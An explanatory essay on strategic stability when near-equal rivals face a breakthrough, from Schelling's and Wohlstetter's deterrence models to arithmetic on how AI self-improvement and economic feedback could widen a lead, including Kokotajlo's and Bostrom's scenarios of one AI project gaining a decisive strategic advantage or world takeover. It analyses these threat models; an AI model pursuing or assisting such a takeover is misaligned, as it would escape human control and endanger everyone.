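# Strategic Stability When One of Several Near-Equal Rivals Makes a Technological Breakthrough

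## What strategic stability, near-parity and breakthrough mean

Strategic stability, a concept from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which no rival gains by attacking first, even in a crisis, and none feels compelled to race. American strategists developed the concept in the 1950s with two countries in mind, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later writers have applied it to cyber weapons and artificial intelligence. Stability comes under strain when rivals are roughly equal and one suddenly gets ahead.

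Rivals are at near-parity when their capabilities are close enough that none can impose its will on another. Suppose two such states, A and B, have similar weapons and budgets. Each could hurt the other badly, but neither could force the other to give up anything important. Then A makes a breakthrough, an advance that raises its capability much faster than the previous trend. B's forces are unchanged on the day of the discovery. Whether trouble follows depends on whether A can use the discovery, whether B will wait while A gets ready, and how soon B will catch up.

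Two lengths of time matter most. The exploitation time is how long A needs to turn the breakthrough into an advantage it can use against B. The follow-on lag is how long B needs to match the breakthrough, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology by imitation, theft, purchase, staff moves or independent discovery. If A needs two years to field anything and B will have the same thing in six months, A has little to gain from haste and B has little to fear. If A needs six months and B needs two years, A has a usable advantage for eighteen months. B has six months to respond before then if it sees this coming.

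### Surprise attack and the origin of the idea

Historians disagree about who first had the idea of stability. Michael Gerson, in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, thinks no one person invented it, and he traces its elements to two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent atomic war, since no victory would be worth the damage suffered in return. William Borden expected atomic powers to attack each other's bomber bases, and thought a well-planned surprise attack could decide a war. Borden's worry dominated the next decade. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25, and American officials still feared that a surprise attack might erase that lead.

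Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, gives most of the credit to Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up fighting only because each feared what the other feared. His example was a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and a small temptation to fire first might grow with each round of this reasoning.

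In Wilson's reconstruction, Schelling took two attempts to turn the story into mathematics. He first tried a simple game in which each side could attack or hold back, with a small chance that either would attack against its better judgment. This produced no spiral. Neither side attacked if that chance was below a critical level, and both did if it was above. So Schelling added warning systems. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, which can start a war by mistake. Each side therefore chooses how sensitive to make its system, and tends to make it more sensitive the more likely the other side is to attack.

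Suppose that whenever B's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, A's rises by *a* points in response, and that B responds to A by *b* points in the same way. The condition for a stable equilibrium, in the reprinted text of Schelling (1980), *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, is that the product of the two responses stays below 1:

*a* × *b* < 1

A jolt to one side is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *ab*). If both responses are 0.5, a jolt of 3 points settles at 4. If both are 1.1, *ab* is 1.21, which is above 1, so each side's fear keeps raising the other's without settling. Wilson stresses that the model is crude in one respect, because each side reacts only to the other's present setting and never anticipates the next one.

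"Stable" is used here as it is in physics. A curved dish wobbles when nudged and comes back to rest, while a pencil balanced on its end falls over. By 1961, in a passage Wilson quotes, Schelling was including technological events, along with accidents, alarms and misinformation, among the things stable deterrence should withstand. But unlike a false alarm, which passes, a breakthrough that makes one side's forces easier to destroy may change how the rivals respond to later shocks, so that the balance can no longer absorb them. Schelling saw something like this in his own model, where certain improvements in warning technology lead each side to run a higher risk of mistaken attack and leave both worse off.

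### Why equal weapons are not enough

The other founding text came from Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that two nuclear powers do not automatically deter each other. Deterrence requires the ability to "strike second", later called second-strike capability, which means being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, Americans had talked of matching Soviet bombers, rockets and engineers. Wohlstetter thought this missed the point, because one outdated bomb on an obsolete plane could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground.

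He thought this much harder to achieve than people assumed. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter put the chance of a given bomber surviving such an attack at about one in a million, even if it was dispersed and heavily sheltered. A retaliatory force also has to do more than survive. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Since it must do all of these things, a rival's advance against any one of them may be enough to defeat it. An advance in tracking submarines, for example, would threaten the force's survival, and one in missile defence would threaten its ability to reach its targets.

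Schelling made the same point about equality in a companion essay to his 1958 paper. In a Western, two gunmen with equally good revolvers are perfectly balanced, but the balance is dangerous because whoever draws first lives. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady hand, neither would have much reason to draw. The gunmen are equal in both cases, but only in the first, Schelling argued, can striking first destroy the other's power to strike back. An enemy who feels safe from a first strike therefore has less reason to launch one, which is why the American defence secretary Robert McNamara could tell senators that he was pleased to see the Soviets protecting their missiles.

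Not everyone separates balance from stability in this way. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, James Acton notes that many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability, and therefore doubt that the concept fits relations between China and the stronger United States. On Schelling's view, near-parity does not determine how safe rivals are. A weaker state with a secure retaliatory force can have a stable relationship with a stronger rival, while two equals without such forces can have a very unstable one.

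### First strikes, arms races and the wider sense

Strategic stability includes first-strike stability and arms-race stability. First-strike stability depends on whether either side would gain by attacking first, given how well each has hidden and protected its weapons. Acton treats this as necessary but not sufficient for stability in a crisis, because panic, bad advice and misread signals can also push a leader into attacking. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more weapons. By 1969, when the superpowers began to negotiate limits on their arsenals, assured retaliation had become what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* calls the "gold standard" of stability, and avoiding a pointless arms race was often added to that standard. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines stability as the absence of incentives to strike first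 in a crisis or to expand nuclear arms.

Acton argues that the two are the same phenomenon over different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. This seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

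Acton's definition is too narrow for a breakthrough because it counts only the arms-building that comes from fear of a nuclear first strike. Rivals also race because they hope to get ahead, or because they fear being second to a technology that nobody has yet turned into a weapon. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines stability more broadly as a situation in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, in intentions as well as capabilities, so that none needs to start or escalate a war unless it deliberately chooses to. This definition leaves room for deliberate war but rules out a war that no side wanted.

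States may not always want stability. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling, while working on arms control, also advised President Kennedy in 1961 on how to use nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis to raise the risk and make the Soviets back down. The United States had allies to defend and wanted leverage as well as safety. A state that has just made a breakthrough may also want leverage, since its new advantage gives it more leverage if the other side feels insecure.

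### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and the commitment problem

A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. It attacks preventively to stop a future shift in power, even if no enemy attack is imminent. A gunman who fires because he sees his rival reach for his holster is acting preemptively. If he fires because his rival has ordered a better gun, due next month, he is acting preventively. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, works well against preemption because striking first gains little if the other side can still retaliate. It works less well against prevention when a state fears that its rival's future weapon might take away its own ability to retaliate.

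Many writers use "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. Horowitz switches from the first to the second within a paragraph while describing the same pressure. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use "preemptive" for an attack on data centres and chip factories meant to stop a rival from completing artificial superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By the definitions above, such an attack is preventive, because the attacker fears what the project will make possible later.

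A state that is pulling ahead can promise not to use its future strength against its rival, and may mean it, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. This is the commitment problem, and the rival can foresee it. Good intentions today do little to solve it, since governments and their aims change. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now, on even terms, rather than accept a bargain that the other state can rewrite in five years. It may still prefer the bargain if war would be destructive enough or the shift in power small enough.

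### What counts as a breakthrough

An advance can break with the previous trend in three ways. It can be a jump in level, where a rival gains several years' worth of progress at once and then continues at the old pace. It can be a jump in the rate of progress, which may be hard to notice at first because the gap starts near zero and widens month by month. Or it can be a new kind of capability that no amount of the old technology would have provided, such as a way of finding submarines that had been undetectable.

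In practice, it can be hard to separate a breakthrough from an ordinary improvement. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett judged it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, and he was fairly optimistic about the balance of terror. Two years later, Wohlstetter pointed out that such warheads were on their way, which had been secret when Blackett wrote, and that this invalidated Blackett's calculations. Making a bomb lighter is an ordinary improvement, but once hydrogen bombs were light enough, they could be carried by a missile that hardly anyone could intercept.

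Katzke and Futerman argue that whether superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage over states that lack it depends on the speed of the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is stronger and means a lead large enough for complete world domination. If military capability improved gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep relative parity. A decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap that also undermined nuclear deterrence. Even an enormous leap can leave stability intact if both sides could still retaliate afterwards, but a modest improvement in the ability to destroy missiles in their silos can undermine it.

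Announced breakthroughs also deserve some suspicion. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed old claims about missiles and aircraft and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, had risen from about $35,000 to some $2 million in eight years. Horowitz likewise describes an early period when people overestimate a technology's effectiveness. But a rival that believes an exaggerated claim may still act on it.

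### Equal capability and equal prospects

Two rivals with equal capabilities today can have very different chances of making the next advance. Those chances depend on things such as how many researchers each rival has, how much money and equipment it can use, how many approaches it is trying, and what it knows but has not published.

A small calculation shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, independently for each rival, and that A's research programme produces them three times as often as B's. Then A has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, chance of making the next one, however equal their arsenals are this morning. Numbers matter too. With two rivals of equal prospects, each has an even chance of being first. With five, each faces an 80 per cent chance that the next breakthrough belongs to someone else. (Real research is less tidy than this, since discoveries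 build on each other and leak.)

If capabilities are equal but B's prospects are worse, B can see its decline coming, and the case for preventive attack can arise before anyone makes a breakthrough. If prospects are equal too, B may choose to race instead of attack. Katzke and Futerman list few circumstances in which a state could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war. One is that its adversaries believe they can win, which requires a close contest. The others are that the adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, or that the project stays secret. Equal prospects may therefore weaken the motive to attack while strengthening the motive to race. A rival's belief about its prospects matters more here than its actual prospects, which are harder to measure than the size of a missile force.

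### States and companies

Some of these terms also apply to companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, can be at near-parity, make breakthroughs, and feel compelled to race because a competitor might get there first. They also keep secrets, but information leaks in ways particular to companies, as when employees leave for competitors or customers study a product they have bought access to. Companies can often imitate each other more easily than armies can. A competitor can train its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities, a technique called distillation, or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

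Companies do not wage war, and they have no first strike to launch or retaliatory force to protect, so the gunmen are a poor guide to their situation. A competitor's breakthrough can ordinarily do no worse than bankrupt a company or lead to its takeover. The commitment problem is also milder, because courts can enforce contracts between companies but cannot make a great power keep its promises, although competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. Stability between companies can therefore only mean that none of them feels compelled to race, for instance by releasing a system before testing it properly.

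The two kinds of actor, states and companies, also overlap. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could develop superintelligence first. Companies run most of those laboratories. A foreign government may see a new model as the start of a shift in military power, even if its developer sees it as a few months' lead over a local competitor.

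## How a short lead in time becomes a gap in capability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He thought this depended on how the frontrunner's lead compares with the length of the takeoff, his word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, even with a lead of only a few months. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once, and possibly none will ever get far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

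The winner of a fast takeoff might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world, though the winner may choose not to use it. This is a very high bar, since a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would presumably keep the leader from reaching it.

### Counting the lead in doublings

A little arithmetic makes Bostrom's comparison more exact. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, so that *L* is the follow-on lag. The leader doubles *L*/*D* times in that period and is therefore ahead by a factor of

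2^(*L*/*D*)

If the rival is 4 months behind the leader and capability doubles every 4 months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. It will still be twice as capable in ten years if neither number changes.

Now suppose progress speeds up once a developer passes some threshold, perhaps because its systems become good enough to do much of the research. From then on its capability doubles every month. The leader passes the threshold first, while the rival is still doubling every four months and needs four months to get there. With capability at the threshold set to 1, the gap opens like this:

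| Months since the leader passed the threshold | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2x |
| 1 | 2 | 0.59 | 3.4x |
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 5.7x |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 9.5x |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16x |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 16x |

The rival reaches every level of capability exactly four months after the leader, both before and after the speed-up. Before the speed-up, capability doubles every four months, so the leader has twice the rival's capability. Once both are doubling every month, the same four-month lead amounts to four doublings, and the leader's capability stays at 16 times the rival's.

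This result no longer holds if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. If the rival passes the threshold one month after the leader instead of four, the leader has doubled only once by then and is ahead by a factor of 2, as before. A lag of two months would give a factor of 4. Faster progress therefore widens the lead only if the lag shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. That seems plausible where catching up requires building data centres, which takes a long time whatever the software can do, and less plausible where the rival can copy a method as soon as it hears of it.

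The gap also depends on how long the fast period lasts. Suppose each developer gets only two months of monthly doubling and then goes back to doubling every four months. The leader pulls ahead to 5.7 times the rival's capability and stays there for two months, until the rival's own burst brings the ratio back down to 2. At the other extreme, each doubling might take half as long as the one before it, so that the first takes four months, the next two, then one, and so on. The leader would then pass every finite level within eight months, just as a rival four months behind was finishing its first doubling. No real project could do that, but the example shows why people who expect runaway progress worry about quite small leads.

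One weakness of the calculation is that the factor depends on how capability is measured. A four-month lag is four months on any measure, but a twofold lead on one measure is a fourfold lead on another that grows as the square of the first. A state that is 16 times better on a benchmark is also not necessarily 16 times stronger.

### Gradual progress and Kokotajlo's mistake

Many people doubt that progress would jump like this, often citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and growth will be continuous and spread among many projects that buy and steal each other's inventions. To get far ahead, a single project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Even if one did gain a small lead, the others would be only slightly weaker and could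 join forces against it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, accepted Christiano's slogan but disputed the conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain such an advantage even if Christiano was right that progress would be gradual (a "soft takeoff"). As part of his case, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 equivalent to roughly 400 points in chess ratings, which means winning about 90 per cent of the time. He inferred that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at some point since the Industrial Revolution. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

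In Kokotajlo's toy model, one project can get far ahead even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. Each project can use all the public discoveries plus any it has kept to itself, so the project with the most private discoveries has the most to work with. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its private stock grows faster than anyone else's.

Kokotajlo thought AI companies could hoard their discoveries fairly well. He argued that people and institutions would not leak ten times as much just because research had sped up, and that investors already tolerate years of losses at AI companies, so a leader would not have to sell its discoveries immediately. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home,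 but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

He imagined the leading companies going quiet, with the frontrunner's lead shrinking from a year at first to six months midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This looks like a slip, since a speedup of 10 to 100 times would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. The pace would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to reach his thirty-year mark.

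A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he thought none of his commenters had caught. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival picks up 50 a year, the leader is two years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival picks up 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas give a lead of about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

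Kokotajlo compared the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project hoards its discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the rear car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries are like a strong tailwind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration. With the tailwind, the front car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

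Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong, but it doesn't follow that a decisive advantage is less likely in a fast century than in a slow one. If the lead a project needs and the lead it can keep both shrink tenfold, its chances are about what they were during the Industrial Revolution, when several great powers kept each other in check. One commenter suggested that leaking and spying might speed up less than technology does, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but did not know whether it would be enough. He tentatively predicted that a decisive advantage is slightly more likely this time than in the past.

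He also thought that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure, but a company that makes more of the progress itself relies less on progress made elsewhere, which also helps its rivals.

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that smaller bodies such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was picturing a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, so their remaining disagreement about companies is partly about politics.

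### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up the leader's research without helping its rivals, if the leader keeps its best system for internal use. If it sells access, its rivals' research speeds up too.

Most of the public evidence about this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work but does not yet operate fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records.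 According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

That is a steep rise in six months, but work does not necessarily go faster because AI does more of it. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process exposes the next slowest. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a project and becomes ten times faster. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

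Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about the level of risk because of problems with its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automates it. If that happens, a developer could pass the threshold in the calculation above while people still do part of the work.

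Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the effect would have to be. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer got no additional researchers or computers. Better AI helps to find better algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. This loop sustains an acceleration if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

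Here *r* is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *c* is how strongly that score responds to algorithmic efficiency. They put *c* at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

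With these values, *e* has to exceed about 0.15, or each doubling of algorithmic efficiency will take longer than the last. That means each extra point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, so that doubling efficiency roughly doubles the research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold of 15 per cent a point with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and research also needs computing, so the true gain in research effort should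 be even smaller.

I would not lean hard on the gap between 9 and 15, because the inputs are so uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using it in their formula roughly doubles *r* and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 per cent a point. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

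The model has one developer, but the same threshold determines whether a lead grows or shrinks when there are two. If the two have equal staff and computers and share nothing, then above the threshold the one with better algorithms also improves faster in percentage terms, so the ratio between them grows. Below it, the follower improves faster because the leader has already made the easier discoveries. At 9 per cent a point, AI research assistants would slow the follower's catching up but not stop it.

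Other evidence from 2026 points towards a stronger loop. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but doesn't show how much it speeds up research.

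The main reason for doubt is that research needs computing power as well as clever researchers. Around 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and even a thousand AI researchers working without rest would have to wait for chips to run theirs. Some better algorithms also bring gains only at larger scale. If that is generally true, a leader with better ideas but no more chips than its rival would soon stop extending its lead.

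Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI would help with some parts of the work much more than others. If a piece of software already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. During a spurt, the leader would open the temporary kind of gap, which closes when the rival has its own spurt. Progress may also be fastest in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, without carrying over to messier work. A large lead in optimising algorithms might then bring only a small lead in tasks such as running a military campaign.

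Forecasters have been cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. Both forecasts predate nearly all the evidence above. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system need not work much faster than the people it replaces.

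### Leads that grow through the economy

A leader might also pull away by using its AI widely and investing the proceeds, even if AI never speeds up its own development much. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this possibility with two blocs, a leader and a follower. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedbacks make an early lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human workers at any task.

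The model tracks the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Call the quality gap *x* and the gap in use *z*. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *dz*

If *a* is negative, knowledge spreads and the quality gap tends to close. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap reinforces itself. Sytsma treats *d* as always negative, because markets fill up and followers adopt the technology. The other two numbers link the gaps. *β* represents how wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and *ρ* represents how better AI attracts more use.

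Even if *a* and *d* are both negative, the lead grows whenever *βρ* is greater than *ad*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so *βρ* is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 for *ad*, and the lead compounds. If *β* and *ρ* were both 0.1, *βρ* would be only 0.01 and the lead would fade. As in Schelling's model of mutual fear, the product of two responses determines whether a disturbance dies out.

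Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. A shortage of chips or electricity can stop it, because a leader cannot use more AI than its hardware will run. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. Its poorer rival stays short of chips, so the shortage then protects the leader's advantage. In this model, slow capital markets only delay the divergence, but quick imitation, markets that fill up early or a leader that invests little of its income in hardware can prevent it.

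Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the lead eventually faded. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share rose from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow capital markets to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast ones.

These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on what Sytsma assumed about *a*. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive *a*, only 82 (5 to 6 per cent) reached that gap, and all but two of those relied on reinvestment in hardware rather than on the flywheel alone.

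The upper limit of 0.50 is also fairly arbitrary. Sytsma got it by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards the quality of a bloc's AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after the follower had copied what it could. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity, but Kokotajlo's error was about this same quantity, the share of the speed-up that the leader keeps.

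Sytsma's more useful point may be that a follower can close one gap and not the others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. In a short essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that such gains in efficiency do not necessarily close the gap in use, and certainly not the gap in infrastructure. A rival whose models are four months behind might be years behind in data centres.

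Economic leads also grow slowly compared with the earlier example, in which a sixteenfold gap opened in four months. The simulated leaders took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap when AI improved itself, and around fourteen and a half when they relied on use and investment. If a follower began a strong campaign to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the income gap reached fivefold, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI but only 12 per cent of cases with it. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and third countries, and he does not claim that a bloc with a hundred times its rival's income could turn that money into military or political dominance.

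## Whether the leader can use the gap before it closes

A lead matters strategically only if the leader can use it before the rival catches up, so the exploitation time has to be shorter than the follow-on lag. The exploitation time includes testing the new capability, building any hardware it needs, deploying it to the people who will use it, and gaining enough confidence in it to take a serious risk.

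Suppose the rival is four months, or about 17 weeks, behind, and the leader makes two advances on the same day. One is software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images the leader already collects. The other is a design for a better missile interceptor, which takes a year to manufacture. Some invented numbers show how differently the two turn out:

| Step | Launcher-finding software | Interceptor |
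|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Building | none | 12 months |
| Deploying | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Gaining confidence | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| Total | 8 weeks | 18 months |

The software gives the leader about nine weeks in which nobody else has it. The interceptors arrive too late, 14 months after the rival has also learnt to make them. If the leader's generals want six months of evidence for the software instead of four weeks, it takes 30 weeks to become usable, which is also too late.

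The test slightly understates the interceptor's advantage because it leaves out the time the rival needs to manufacture its own. If the rival goes through the same steps at the same speed, its interceptors arrive in month 22, and only the leader has interceptors for four months. That could matter in a crisis, but by then the rival has understood the weapon for over a year and had time to prepare for it.

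The test can also overstate how long the leader has, because a rival can spoil an advance without matching it. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment compared how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, pointed out that many adaptations are cheap. A state can hang netting over its roads or send out decoy trucks without matching the leader's AI. If the rival does this by week 10, the nine weeks shrink to two.

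### Why the military may be slower than the laboratory

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, that even abundant AI capabilities are no use to a military that can't absorb them. Horowitz likewise thinks leading in technology matters less than working out how to fight with it, because those who work that out tend to win.

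A military can trust a new technology too little or too much. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already good enough, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Horowitz calls this a trust gap and expects it to follow an early period of overconfidence. A trust gap lengthens the exploitation time, while overconfidence shortens it because the leader skips tests it ought to run. An overconfident leader may then act on an advantage it doesn't have.

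AI might speed up some of these steps by automating design, testing and paperwork. But sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Winter-Levy expects political and institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, though he thinks nobody can know by how much.

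### Why a large lead may not disarm a rival

Even a very large lead has limited use against a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove that ability. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks used to order retaliation, or intercept whatever missiles survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise masks. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine from somewhere else. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could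 make the whole attack fail.

AI has a better chance against mobile missiles, which Russia and China carry on large trucks. The United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software could use them to narrow the search. But Horowitz notes that knowing where a launcher is at a given moment isn't enough. The truck may move before the attacker can pass its position to its forces and fire.

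A 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon may not be enough to destroy them all. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers. If the chances are independent, it destroys all the submarines 90 per cent of the time, but all 110 targets only 33 per cent of the time. Real failures would probably come in clusters, since one good decoy design could work against the software everywhere. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also means that a failed strike could leave far more weapons intact.

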